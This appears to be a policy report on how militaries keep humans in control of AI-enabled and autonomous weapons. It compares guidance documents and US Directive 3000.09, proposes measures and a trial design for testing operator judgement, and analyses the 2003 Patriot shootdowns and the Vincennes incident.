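The simplified grid leaves out ethics, which Assaad and Hepworth consider too broad and subjective for a technical model. It also no longer treats the political stage of the IEEE framework separately, so a team could fill in all twelve boxes without asking whether to use the system in a particular war. Nobody outside the team has to inspect the grid, and the commission has not adopted the note as its own view.

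The human-factors annex to the European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025) contains a story and an analysis of it, with no form to complete. Its readers include people with no knowledge of military operations. In the story, a drone operator has to stop enemy armoured vehicles while jamming threatens her radio link. Her new drone can finish an attack by itself if the link fails, but its AI cannot distinguish friend from foe because both sides use similar equipment. She has used the drone in the field only twice.

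She keeps the autonomous mode off while flying over her own side. A colleague then tries a manual attack and loses the connection on the final approach. She switches the mode on, confirms the vehicle she wants to hit and loses the video several hundred metres short of it. Her teammate, who still has video from a second drone high above, tells her the vehicle has been immobilised.

The agency's working group uses the story to list good and bad effects on the task, the operator, the team and the wider organisation. Some of these effects conflict. For example, richer feedback can reduce the operator's mental workload, but losing the link increases it because she no longer knows what the drone is doing. Nobody can abort the attack then, either. The group concludes that human control has to come "before the loop", through rules of engagement and priorities settled in advance. It also wants training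 to cover what happens if the drone loses its target, including whether it searches for the same vehicle or a different one.

This story is a good way to show an official why a "human in the loop" requirement can fail. It would be harder to use as a procurement document, because buyers could not assess a supplier against it until someone turned its lessons into requirements, such as a rule that the drone must never choose a second target.

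### The same words in a declaration and in an order

West (2024), in *Moving toward Best Practices in Accountability and Military Use of AI*, examines the American-sponsored Political Declaration on military AI, which 54 states had endorsed by September 2024. The declaration is meant for governments, and its ten measures cover development, deployment and use. One measure calls for training that helps people understand a system's limits and reduces the risk of automation bias.

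Under another measure, personnel should exercise "appropriate care". West traces the phrase to US Directive 3000.09, which applies it to everyone who authorises, directs or operates weapons with autonomous functions. She takes it to mean making conscious decisions that fit the context, informed by training and knowledge of the system, the target, the surroundings and the law. The declaration is not legally binding, so a state that endorses it and then neglects training breaks no rule, whereas an American commander who ignores the directive breaks department policy. West argues that commanders need predictable systems, training and discipline before they can accept responsibility for using AI, and advised Canada to build these into its military doctrine.

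### Two approvals before an American autonomous weapon reaches a unit

Directive 3000.09 is binding on the whole US defence department, and Britain's Ministry of Defence has its own mandatory rules on AI in JSP 936. The US directive dates from 2012, and the current text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), took effect on 25 January 2023. The directive covers autonomous weapons and semi-autonomous ones, which attack only targets that an operator has selected.

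Some duties apply to both kinds. Designers must make the controls understandable to trained operators, show the system's status and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The armed services must test the weapons under realistic conditions, arrange legal reviews and certify that operators are trained to exercise appropriate judgement.

Most autonomous weapons also need two senior reviews. If the US Army wanted the munition from the earlier example, which searches for rocket launchers on its own, the process would run as follows.

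1. Before formal development, which for large programmes begins after early research has reduced the technical risks, the army submits the design to three officials. They are the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second most senior military officer. All three must approve.

2. The officials verify that the design lets commanders and operators exercise appropriate judgement and that it accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. The munition must keep to the area and time its commander intended, and otherwise stop or ask the operator. There must also be a test plan and a preliminary legal review.

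3. The army develops and tests the munition.

4. Before fielding, which means making it available for real operations, the army submits it again. The under secretary for acquisition and sustainment takes the place of the research official. The reviewers now want demonstrated results instead of plans. They verify that the interface, training and doctrine have been shown to allow human judgement, that monitoring is in place to spot changes that could cause failures, and that the legal review is complete.

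5. If the reviewers withhold approval, the department's flow chart ends with the instruction "Do not develop or field the system."

An approval covers a particular use. If the army later wanted to use the munition against other targets or in a city, and the change were substantial enough to fall outside what the officials had approved, the munition would have to go through both reviews again. Commanders in the field may not extend a weapon's approved use on their own authority.

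The directive sets no minimum checking time and no maximum error rate. It requires designers to minimise failures, and defines this as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". The reviewers have to decide what is acceptable. They can therefore account for the differences between an air defence gun and a loitering munition, but two sets of reviewers can also apply very different standards to the same weapon.

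According to Breaking Defense, the 2023 revision of the directive grew from 15 pages to 24 but imposed no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons. It added the flow chart and a working group to guide programmes through the process. The experts Breaking Defense interviewed found the clearer procedure helpful. Human Rights Watch (2023) accepted that the department was serious about having a process but called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks.

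### Systems that do not need the senior review

Four kinds of weapon can skip both reviews:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
- weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships against sudden or massed attacks, if an operator supervises them and they target objects, not people;
- supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels, again against objects;
- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-physical force, such as jamming, against objects.

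The second exemption includes much of air defence, where Bode found that operators had only seconds to decide. A practical reason for the exemption is that a ship under missile attack needs a weapon that reacts quickly. The duties on design, testing and training still apply.

The European Defence Agency describes the drone in its story as fully autonomous. Under the American definitions it would probably count as semi-autonomous, because the operator chose the vehicle and the AI only guided the drone to it. If the software looked for another vehicle after losing the first, the drone would be selecting its own target and would normally need senior review. One line of code could make that difference, and the operator might not know about it. Just Security, an online forum on security law, argued in July 2026 that people routinely confuse such categories and that a new version of the directive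 should tighten its definitions.

The directive leaves a larger gap around decision-support software because it covers only weapon systems. The software that flagged the warehouse would fall outside it if the army bought it as a separate intelligence tool. If the same software were part of a weapon and suggested targets to its operator, it would count as semi-autonomous. The duties on interfaces and training would then apply, but the senior review would not. In both cases, the three officials would not have to ask whether an analyst can judge the recommendations properly, even if the software proposed hundreds of targets a day.

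*Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, argues for treating the software-driven kill chain, the sequence from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system in its own right. This would require a new definition in the regulations and could bring target-recommendation software under the directive. The software would undergo the senior review only if it also met the definition of an autonomous weapon.

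American targeting doctrine, which does cover the work of analysts, has not filled the gap. The Pentagon revised it in April 2026 but did not publish the text, which Bloomberg reporters saw. According to their report, carried by NDTV as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, the doctrine anticipates systems in which AI initiates actions and people monitor them. It also calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" on decisions made with AI but does not supply any. A Pentagon official told the reporters that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

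### Whether the American rules still apply in late 2026

The future of Directive 3000.09 is unsettled. In March, the Congressional Research Service (2026) still listed the January 2023 text as the latest version. On 5 June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the defence department, now called the Department of War, to update the directive by 3 September and review it every year.

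The 2023 text was still in *DoW Issuances*, the Department of War's official list of directives, on 13 August. No news report of a replacement had appeared by early December, but this is only weak evidence that there isn't one, because the department changed its targeting doctrine in April without telling the public. The 2023 text is the latest confirmed version, but it may no longer be in force.

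The memorandum does not specify how the reviews should change. It directs agencies to adopt AI faster and remove unnecessary barriers, but also to ensure that systems are controllable, which it defines as people being able to monitor a system and take corrective action. The department could therefore keep the two reviews, shorten them or exempt more weapons in an updated directive and still claim to follow the memorandum. Annual review gives the department a regular chance to correct mistakes, but also to loosen rules that slow it down.

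Other American guidance may also change, including the department's Responsible AI Toolkit and its guide to testing how people and systems work together. In a new memorandum, the White House rescinded its previous one on AI and national security, along with the associated guidance, and ordered the department to bring all relevant policies into line. It also set an early October deadline for standard methods of testing AI in national security, which the defence and intelligence agencies must submit for review before any publication.

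One provision requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system that the armed forces depend on, or materially modify it without the government's approval. The White House says this is to protect troops from losing a tool in the middle of a mission. The provision also means that a supplier who discovers a dangerous fault in deployed software cannot switch the software off, and only the government can decide to stop using it.

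### How the documents compare

The table sets out what each document asks for and who can enforce it.

| Document | Form, and what the user produces | Intended user | Stage | Who checks | If the user ignores it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stumborg and colleagues | Question bank; contract clauses or a completed checklist | Procurement staff and commanders | Procurement and before an operation | Nobody, unless a buyer or commander adopts the questions | Nothing, unless a contract or order includes them |
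| Assaad and Hepworth | Template; a risk assessment updated at each stage | Development teams | Planning to deployment | Nobody outside the team | Nothing |
| European Defence Agency annex | Case study; nothing to complete | Designers, officials and the public | Mainly use, with lessons for design and training | Nobody | Nothing |
| Political Declaration, as West describes it | List of measures; for example, a training programme | Governments | Development, deployment and use | Each state for itself | No legal penalty |
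| Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 | Binding policy; a case for each review, or a record of why the weapon is exempt | US armed services and commanders | Before formal development, before fielding and during use | Three senior officials at each review | The weapon may not go ahead without approval or a waiver |

Only the directive gives somebody the power to stop a weapon, but it does not cover separate decision-support software. The voluntary documents apply more widely. Stumborg and colleagues cover many kinds of intelligent autonomous systems, and Assaad and Hepworth use the example of software that helps a commander make decisions.

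### When a checklist becomes paperwork

The AutoPractices team worries that people tick off checklists just to get a product delivered. For example, a programme manager with a delivery date might have to state on a form whether operators can understand the system's recommendations. The manager could give the plausible answer "Yes, after training" without anyone testing it. If a commander reads the form six months later and assumes that somebody did, the unit might be less careful than it would have been without the form.

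Long lists make this more likely. At two minutes a question, a commander would need nearly nineteen hours to answer all 565 of CNA's questions. Stumborg and colleagues expected users to tailor the list, which would shorten it but also let a hurried user leave out the awkward questions.

Pressure to deliver quickly is now official American policy. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a law firm's guide for contractors, describes a strategy memo built around the idea that "speed wins". The department's AI office must measure how quickly designated projects deploy their systems and report the figures monthly to the under secretary for research and engineering. An extra week spent testing whether analysts notice errors would make those figures worse, and they would not capture a benefit such as preventing an attack on the wrong house.

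Defenders of checklists can reply that the problem is how the answers are used. If a reviewer can refuse approval, "yes, after training" may no longer be enough, even if the questions are the same as on a voluntary form. Directive 3000.09 requires reviewers to verify before fielding that the interface and training have been demonstrated to allow human judgement. A manager who knows this in advance has a reason to pay for the test early, since failing at the end would delay the weapon far more than an extra week of testing.

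This reply is sound but incomplete, because the American reviews also have weaknesses. All the reviewers belong to the department that wants the weapon. The under secretary for research and engineering, who receives the monthly speed figures, is also one of the three officials who decide whether a weapon may enter development. All three must agree, which offers some protection because an official in a hurry cannot approve a weapon alone.

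A strict review also gives managers a reason to avoid it. A programme that can describe its weapon as semi-autonomous avoids both reviews. The directive requires the department to record the grounds for any exemption before development and again before fielding. The working group can advise on whether a weapon needs review, but only if somebody asks. The temptation to produce convenient paperwork therefore now arises when a programme classifies its weapon. In urgent cases, the deputy secretary can also waive the senior reviews, but the separate duties on testing and legal review still apply.

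Outsiders also cannot see whether the power to refuse has ever been used. Stumborg and colleagues reported in December 2021 that nobody had put forward a weapon that needed the review in the nine years since the department created it. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that officials repeatedly declined to say which weapons had gone through the revised process. The review may have discouraged engineers from proposing risky weapons, or programmes may have designed and labelled their weapons to stay outside it, and the public record fits both explanations.

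Even a strict review examines the weapon and the training months or years before a particular crew uses the weapon, so it cannot show whether an analyst at the end of a long shift is still opening the drone video. Commanders have a duty to use weapons as the tests and training assumed, but they do not need the three officials' approval for each operation. Before an operation, a shorter checklist that a commander could complete and a superior could reject would be more useful.

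A question bank and the power to refuse approval work better together. The American reviewers must verify "appropriate levels of human judgment", but the directive gives no figure or test method for doing so. CNA's questions carry no authority, though they could be turned into tests. If the reviewers required test results for a few of these questions, a manager could not satisfy them with a confident assertion. The reviewers would still have to decide what result proves that an operator is exercising judgement, because a signature or a click on "approve" does not prove it.

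## How to measure whether an operator is in control

A click on "approve" looks the same in a log whether the analyst spent twenty minutes on the drone video or never opened it. Testers can use several measures to tell the two apart, though the easiest to collect are the least informative. They can record how long the analyst took, what information the analyst opened and how often the analyst rejected a recommendation. If testers plant recommendations they know to be wrong (seeded errors), they can also count how many of these the analyst caught and how many correct recommendations the analyst rejected. Finally, they can ask the analyst to predict what the system will do.

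### Review time and opened files

Software can log review time automatically. A very short time can show that a review was incomplete. If the drone video runs for three minutes and the analyst approved the strike after twenty seconds, the analyst did not watch it all. A long time is much weaker evidence of a careful review, because the analyst may have been on the phone. An experienced analyst may also need one minute for a case that takes a beginner fifteen. If a unit imposes a twenty-minute minimum, the average will rise to twenty minutes whether or not analysts spend that time reviewing.

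A log of opened files can show that the analyst looked beyond the phone data, but not whether they understood what they saw, and it omits anything they learned by asking a colleague. The sources of the files also matter, because three reports based on the same phone records are hardly better than one. Eye tracking can establish that someone looked at the part of the screen with the children in it, but people sometimes look straight at something without noticing it.

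### Two operators with the same override rate

The override rate is the share of recommendations that an operator rejects. It doesn't measure whether the operator rejected the right ones. Suppose two operators each review the same 100 recommendations, of which 10 are wrong. If one rejects the 10 wrong recommendations and the other rejects 10 correct ones, both have an override rate of 10%.

| | Operator A | Operator B |
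|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 10% | 10% |
| Wrong recommendations rejected | 1 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Correct recommendations rejected | 9 of 90 | 2 of 90 |
| Hit rate | 10% | 80% |
| False-alarm rate | 10% | about 2.2% |
| d′ | 0 | about 2.85 |

The hit rate is the share of wrong recommendations that the operator rejects, and does not refer to striking a target. The false-alarm rate is the share of correct recommendations that the operator rejects. Operator A approves nine bad attacks and operator B approves two, but they have the same override rate, so a supervisor who saw only that rate would think they were equally careful.

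The last row comes from signal detection theory, which researchers developed in the 1950s, partly to study radar. The theory assumes that every recommendation strikes the operator as more or less suspicious, and that wrong ones look more suspicious on average. Plotted on a graph, the impressions form two overlapping bell curves, one for correct recommendations and one for wrong ones. The operator rejects everything above a personal cut-off point. The measure d′ (pronounced "d prime") is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations:

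d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a percentage into a position on a standard bell curve, with 50% at zero. For operator B, z(80%) is 0.84 and z(2.2%) is −2.01, so d′ is 0.84 − (−2.01), or 2.85. For operator A, the two rates are equal, so d′ is zero, and the operator would have done just as well by rejecting one recommendation in ten at random.

d′ measures how well operators tell good recommendations from bad, separately from how readily they reject recommendations. If a course on automation bias raises the hit rate (bad recommendations rejected) from 40% to 60% and the false-alarm rate (good ones rejected) from 5% to about 13%, d′ stays at about 1.39. The course has made operators quicker to reject recommendations but no better at judging them. A ministry might still want the course because fewer bad attacks would get through, but more rocket crews would be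 missed. d′ can't show whether that trade-off is worthwhile, because the formula counts a mistaken attack on an empty shed and one on a full house as the same error.

Small tests also give imprecise estimates. If an operator catches 8 of 10 errors, the 95% confidence interval for the true hit rate is about 44% to 97%. A promotion board should therefore give little weight to the difference between scores of 8 and 6.

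### Asking operators what the system will do

Hit rates measure only how well operators catch errors that the testers thought of. A prediction test comes closer to measuring the understanding and foresight that the AutoPractices Project counts as part of human agency. Testers pause an exercise and ask the operator, for example, whether the software will flag a baker's van, or whether the drone will look for a second vehicle if it loses the first. They then let the system run and compare its behavior with the operator's answer.

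Testers have to score an operator's predictions separately for the cases where the software fails. If 90 of 100 recommendations are correct, an operator who always predicts that the software will be right scores 90% without foreseeing a single failure. Testers can also ask how confident the operator is in each recommendation. Researchers call trust calibrated when this confidence matches the software's accuracy, so that about 80% of the recommendations an operator is 80% sure of prove correct.

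Kwik (2022), in *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, holds that predictability depends on understanding the weapon, understanding the surroundings and limiting the conditions of use. A prediction score alone therefore won't show whether an operator who misjudges the drone needs a better manual, a better map or narrower orders.

### NATO's six dimensions, with blanks to fill in

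Researchers who work with NATO have tried to turn such ideas into system requirements. *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, by Boardman and McNeish, describes six dimensions of human control that a NATO team developed. Boardman and McNeish work at the British defence ministry's research laboratory, but their paper is not British policy. Each dimension is a matter of degree, and the tests in the right-hand column illustrate how a project might assess it.

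| Dimension | A possible test |
|---|---|
| Freedom to choose among the available courses of action | Compare the options on the screen with those that experts list for the same case |
| Ability to change the system's behaviour, live or in advance | Order an abort or a new boundary and see whether the system obeys |
| Time to decide and intervene | Shorten the time in steps until operators start to miss seeded errors |
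| Understanding of the situation | Freeze the exercise, blank the screen and ask where the civilians are |
| Understanding of the system | Ask which data led to a recommendation and how old they are |
| Ability to predict the system's behaviour and the effects of its environment | Ask what will happen next, then let the system run |

A NATO task group drafted sample requirements for each dimension. One would require a system to give a trained person "[sufficient time]" to understand the situation, predict the system's behaviour, decide and act. Each project has to replace the bracketed words with its own figure and supply its own acceptance test. Boardman and McNeish expect many of these tests to involve users in live or simulated conditions.

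Testing can help fill in the blank. If operators caught 70% of seeded errors with twenty minutes per recommendation and 40% with five, a buyer would know that the shorter time doubled the share of errors missed. Somebody would still have to decide whether missing 30%, even with twenty minutes, was acceptable. The sample requirements improve on "appropriate levels of human judgment" because a project using them must make that decision and write it down, so that a tester can hold the supplier to it.

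When people exercise control by setting limits beforehand, testers can observe little of it during the mission. Boardman and McNeish note that jamming, very fast attacks or sheer numbers of systems can make this approach necessary by ruling out live supervision. A count of interventions would be zero however good the control was, so testers would have to examine the limits and whether the person who set them could foresee what the system would do within them.

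### Measuring the crew as well as the individual

IDA, an American research institute that advises the Pentagon, argued in a 2021 briefing that testers should measure the team that the person and the machine form, as well as each separately. It wanted the team measures to be quantitative, objective and relevant to the mission. Most targeting cells contain several people. *Team Metrics* (2024), a paper on groups of operators who control several drones, calls for measures of coordination and readiness across the whole group.

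The two-analyst rule in the warehouse example shows why testers need to examine analysts together. If each analyst catches 40% of errors and they work independently, together they will catch 64%. If they rely on the same misleading screen, the figure may stay close to 40%. The rule also leads to more false alarms. If each analyst wrongly rejects 5% of correct recommendations and either can veto a target, two independent analysts will reject nearly 10% of them. Testing the analysts one at a time would not measure these combined rates. It would also miss the problem in a crew where the junior analyst spots the error and the senior one talks them out of it.

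American test guidance covers several of the right subjects. The Department of Defense's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), a guidebook on developmental test and evaluation, calls on testers to examine calibrated trust, human-machine teaming and the fit between people and systems while engineers can still change the design cheaply. The department's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) calls for repeated evaluation as a system's abilities grow. Both predate the White House memorandum of June 2026, so the department may revise them.

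In its summary of a 2024 symposium in Amsterdam, NATO still listed "robust evaluation metrics" for human control among the things researchers needed to develop.

### A trial that could test a toolkit

With these measures, researchers could find out whether a toolkit changes what operators do. A trial of the AutoPractices toolkit might go as follows.

1. The researchers turn the advice for operators into a fixed package. It might consist of a two-day course with right, wrong and ambiguous recommendations, a screen that shows the data behind each one, and a rule that analysts consult a second source.

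2. They recruit crews that already review targets and assign each crew at random to the package or to a comparison group. The comparison crews get two days of the ordinary training, so that any difference does not simply reflect extra hours in a classroom. Whole crews go into one group or the other because colleagues talk, and an analyst who had taken the new course would soon pass on its tips.

3. Every analyst then works alone through 20 recommendations in a simulator. One contains a seeded error, and its position varies so that nobody can warn a colleague. Experienced officers and lawyers have agreed on the right answers beforehand, using only the information that the analyst will have.

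4. The researchers announce their main measure before they see any results: the share of analysts in each group who reject the seeded error. They also compare false alarms on the other 19 recommendations, to catch a package that only makes people suspicious. Review times, opened files and predictions can help to explain the result.

5. Six months later, the crews take a second test with new cases and no warning about what it contains. A gain that has vanished by then would suggest that the unit needs refresher courses, or that the first test measured little more than fresh memories of the classroom.

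6. The researchers count every crew in its original group, even if it skipped part of the course. Otherwise the keenest crews would make the package look better than it is.

Such a trial would test only whether operators act differently, which is the third link in the chain from toolkit to fewer wrongful attacks. Because the researchers give the package to the crews, the trial would not show whether a ministry would have adopted it unprompted. The trial would also leave out most of the toolkit, including the advice on procurement and on setting risk thresholds, which a two-day course cannot represent. A good result for the package would not show that those parts work.

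If the package worked, researchers could not tell whether the effect came from the course, the screen or the second-source rule. A ministry that could afford only one of them would need another trial with more groups.

### How many operators the trial needs

Suppose that 40% of analysts with ordinary training catch the seeded error, and the researchers want to be able to detect a rise to 60%. By convention, they accept a 5% risk of announcing a difference when there is none (the significance level) and want an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real (the power). If each analyst contributes one observation, the number needed in each group is roughly:

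n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.4] ÷ (0.6 − 0.4)² ≈ 94

The figures 1.96 and 0.84 are the positions on the bell curve that correspond to the chosen significance and power.

The formula assumes that the 94 analysts are independent, but members of the same crew are not. They share a commander, an instructor and a set of habits. If a commander scolds people for slowing things down, all ten members of the crew may accept the error, and the researchers learn little from the tenth result that they had not learned from the first nine. The intraclass correlation measures this resemblance as the share of total variation that comes from differences between crews. It is zero when crew members are no more alike than analysts from different crews, and one when all ten always give the same answer, in which case the crew counts as a single person.

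To allow for the resemblance, researchers multiply the sample by 1 + (crew size − 1) × the intraclass correlation. For crews of ten and a correlation of 0.1, the multiplier is 1.9. Each group then needs about 180 analysts in 18 crews, for a total of 360 analysts in 36 crews. The value of 0.1 is an assumption, and at 0.2 each group would need 27 crews. If postings took two of the ten members from every crew before the six-month test, each group would have to start with about 20 crews, assuming a correlation of 0.1.

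A smaller improvement is much harder to detect. To detect a rise from 40% to 50%, each group would need about 385 independent analysts, or 73 crews if the correlation within crews is 0.1. Few countries have that many targeting crews available, so allies might have to run the trial together. Seeding more errors per analyst would help a little, but one person's answers also tend to be similar, and an exercise full of mistakes would make everyone more alert.

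A trial with three crews in each group could still show that a screen is confusing or that nobody follows the second-source rule. It would be a poor basis for concluding whether the package works.

### What a simulator leaves out

Testers can know for certain which recommendations are wrong only in a simulator or a similar setting. After a real strike, the evidence may be under rubble in territory that the army does not hold. But simulators are less realistic, because analysts know that nobody will die if they make a mistake and that somebody is watching them. This may make them either careless or unusually diligent. An hour in a simulator also cannot reproduce the fourth night shift in a row, or the anger after rockets have killed people the analysts knew.

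Detection rates from a simulator may be too high because errors are likely to be more frequent there than in real use. Even one error in 20 recommendations is a lot for software that an army trusts enough to use, and an analyst who has seen 500 good recommendations in a row has less reason to examine the next one closely. The comparison between the two groups is more reliable than the rates themselves, since both groups face the same artificial conditions, but it could still be misleading if the course works only on people who expect planted errors.

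The software also makes testing difficult. CSIAC (2025), a US defence information centre, warned in a presentation on the American guidebook that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI-enabled systems. Small and sometimes undetectable changes in the input can alter the output. The analysts in the trial may have learned to spot failures that the next version does not have, and may miss the new ones. Joining several systems can have a similar effect, and Boardman and McNeish warn that people may control each system separately yet lose control of the combination.

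Armed forces could reduce some of these problems by planting errors in real work. Airports already do this by inserting images of fake weapons into X-rays of real luggage, then telling the screener it was a test. A targeting cell could do the same with invented recommendations, which analysts would review while tired, busy and unsure which ones were real. The software would have to withdraw each invented target as soon as the analyst decided, because a failure could put a real building on the strike list.

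## What investigations and reports show about operators of deployed systems

Investigators of real accidents can study conditions that simulators leave out, such as a crew's belief that a missile is about to kill it. They can usually establish which rule applied and what the operators did, but without a comparison group they can only estimate what the same crew would have done under a different rule. They also seldom examine crews that acted correctly. About sixty Patriot air defence units took part in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and the public record is mostly about the few involved in mistakes.

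Those mistakes are still among the best documented cases of people failing to control an automated weapon. The Patriot's software followed programmed criteria and did not learn from data as newer AI systems do, but its operators, like those of newer systems, had to decide whether to believe a machine's classification of something they could not see.

### The Patriot crew that followed its rules

On 23 March 2003, an American Patriot missile destroyed a Royal Air Force Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The Patriot's computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation (radar-homing) missile heading straight for the battery. The rules of engagement allowed the Patriot crew to fire in self-defence, and the crew complied with them, according to *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the Ministry of Defence's published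 summary of the British inquiry.

Several earlier failures had made the wrong decision look correct. The computer's criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered missiles from all over the world, and the Tornado matched them once it began its descent. The battery's crew sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft are supposed to answer automatically, but received no answer. The inquiry concluded that the Tornado's transponder had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit did not display. Coalition aircraft also used a second, unencrypted identification code, but the battery had not loaded it. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and the crew could reach battalion headquarters only through a neighbouring unit's radio.

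The crew had about a minute to decide. Their instructors had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, but had not focused on how to recognise false alarms. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

This is strong evidence by the standards of the field. The British board had the Tornado's data recorder, the wreckage and witness statements from both countries, and it criticised British equipment and instructions as well as American ones. Its estimate of what a delay would have achieved is also unusually specific. But the published version is only six pages long, and outsiders cannot read the testimony behind it.

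### A second look that failed ten days later

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a person to take a second look before a Patriot fired, so they had units put their launchers on standby. The system could stay in automatic mode and keep classifying objects, but it could not fire until somebody returned a launcher to "ready".

Under this new procedure, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) reconstructs the incident. Hawley is a US Army psychologist who had worked on the system for more than 35 years and led the army's later study of its operators.

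1. Electromagnetic interference produced a false track on the radar, which the system classified as a ballistic missile.
2. The tactical director at battalion headquarters gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." He wanted the batteries to prepare.
3. The batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The director either did not know this would happen or forgot it under pressure.
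4. The interceptor used its own seeker to look for the ballistic missile. There was none, and it found the F/A-18.

The standby rule put a human decision back into the process, but the person making it did not realise they were deciding to fire. A procedure that required the director to say "fire" would have been harder to misunderstand.

The official account is less clear. Ricks (2004), in *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (reposted by the AI Incident Database), reported that the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles after operators had judged the threat to be real, which sounds like a deliberate order to fire. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reported that soldiers had also violated standard launch procedures, but the military's published summary gave no details. Hawley believes that the crews did what they had been trained to do.

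The accounts also differ on blame. Hawley writes that an army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not aborting the missile in flight, a recommendation Hawley attributes to hindsight bias. A spokeswoman for US Central Command told reporters that no disciplinary action was warranted. Commanders may have rejected the board's recommendation. Hawley's account is more detailed, and he discussed the case with members of the investigating team, but he had been warning the army about automatic mode since 1992 and so was not a neutral observer.

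### Nine missiles among 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, judged the Patriot's missile defence in Iraq a substantial success. Patriot crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. Eight of the interceptions succeeded and the ninth probably did. None of the missiles caused damage or casualties.

Over the same thirty days, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so the two shootdowns amount to roughly one in 20,000 sorties. But the Patriots engaged only eleven targets, and two of those, or 18%, were friendly aircraft. A crew could watch the software handle thousands of flights without incident and reasonably conclude that it was reliable. To decide whether to fire, however, the crew needed to know how often the software was right when it reported a missile.

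There were probably more than two false reports, because crews did not fire on every one. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021), a study of air defence accidents, quotes a reporter who had been embedded with Patriot batteries and described operators seeing targets that did not exist and friendly aircraft marked as missiles. Nobody has published a count, so it is impossible to calculate how often crews correctly ignored the software.

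The Defense Science Board found that the Patriot's largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack but was a poor match for a sky full of friendly aircraft. It also found that the electronic identification system had performed very poorly. Training exercises had already revealed this weakness, and the board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it.

### How the army abandoned its own restriction

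When the army first fielded the Patriot in 1984, it told units not to use automatic mode, a rule that might have prevented both shootdowns if it had stayed in force. Hawley's early research had supported the rule, because the software handled ambiguous situations badly. An engineer at the manufacturer told him that the logic for automatic mode came from an earlier system, Safeguard. That system was designed to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space, so its designers did not have to worry much about passing aircraft.

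The restriction ended during the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq fired ballistic missiles, which arrive too fast for people to manage each step of an interception, so units switched to automatic mode. There were reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, but no shootdowns. The army was very pleased with the system and, according to Hawley, then reduced the crews' training and experience. Bode and Watts cite an account in which the officer who decided to fire on the Tornado was a 22-year-old second lieutenant who had just finished training.

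Since 1987, US law has required an "affirmative human decision" before a missile defence system uses lethal force, but according to Bode and Watts, nobody has ever defined the phrase. Hawley saw the requirement have little effect on design or operations. In his experience, officials considered it met with little more than "a warm body" at the console.

*Machine Failing* (2024), a study of military accidents that includes the Patriot shootdowns, puts more weight on how armed forces acquire software. They often leave the work to contractors and give users little say, so the causes of an accident can go back decades. The Safeguard logic fits this explanation well, but procurement does not fully explain the outcome, since the army knew enough in 1984 to restrict the mode and later chose to use it. Better procurement might have produced a better automatic mode, but somebody would still have had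 to resist cutting the training after the mode appeared to work.

### What changed after the shootdowns

The strictest change came directly after the loss of the F/A-18. The US Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, barred them from firing without its specific permission for each launch, even in self-defence. No Patriot fired again during the campaign, so the restriction held, but no more ballistic missiles arrived either. Hawley warns that there is often too little time to ask permission when one arrives. The restriction was still in place when he wrote in 2017.

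Training changed less. Instructors added situations like those of 2003 and taught crews to question the computer's classifications. The army also accepted that the system could be wrong, which Hawley regards as perhaps the most important change. But the courses did not become much longer, and soldiers still moved to other jobs before becoming proficient. In later tests of software upgrades, crews kept making the same kinds of mistake, particularly when an exercise departed from its script. These tests are the closest thing to a follow-up measurement in the public record, and they suggest that crews did not apply the new lessons well in unfamiliar situations. Hawley gives no error rates from before or after the change.

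The British recommendations relied less on the judgement of Patriot crews. The Ministry of Defence wanted every aircraft to test its identification signal with a ground station after take-off. It also wanted the Tornado's cockpit to show a warning for every type of transponder failure. A pilot who knew about the fault could have followed the existing procedure for returning without a signal.

The Defense Science Board called for more operator control, with new software, displays and training to support it. Hawley agrees that crews need more ways to influence an engagement, but warns that crews who insist on examining every missile could be overwhelmed when many arrive at once. He wants crews to learn from difficult cases when to trust the system, which takes longer than learning a drill.

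### Two warships with the same radar data

On 3 July 1988, the crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. Unlike the Patriot crews, who trusted a wrong classification, the Vincennes crew misread correct information on their screens.

The rules of engagement had become looser the year before, giving commanders in the region much more freedom to shoot first if they believed they were under threat. The change followed an attack in May 1987 on another American ship, the USS Stark. Its captain held his fire while an Iraqi jet approached, and the jet's missiles killed 37 of his crew.

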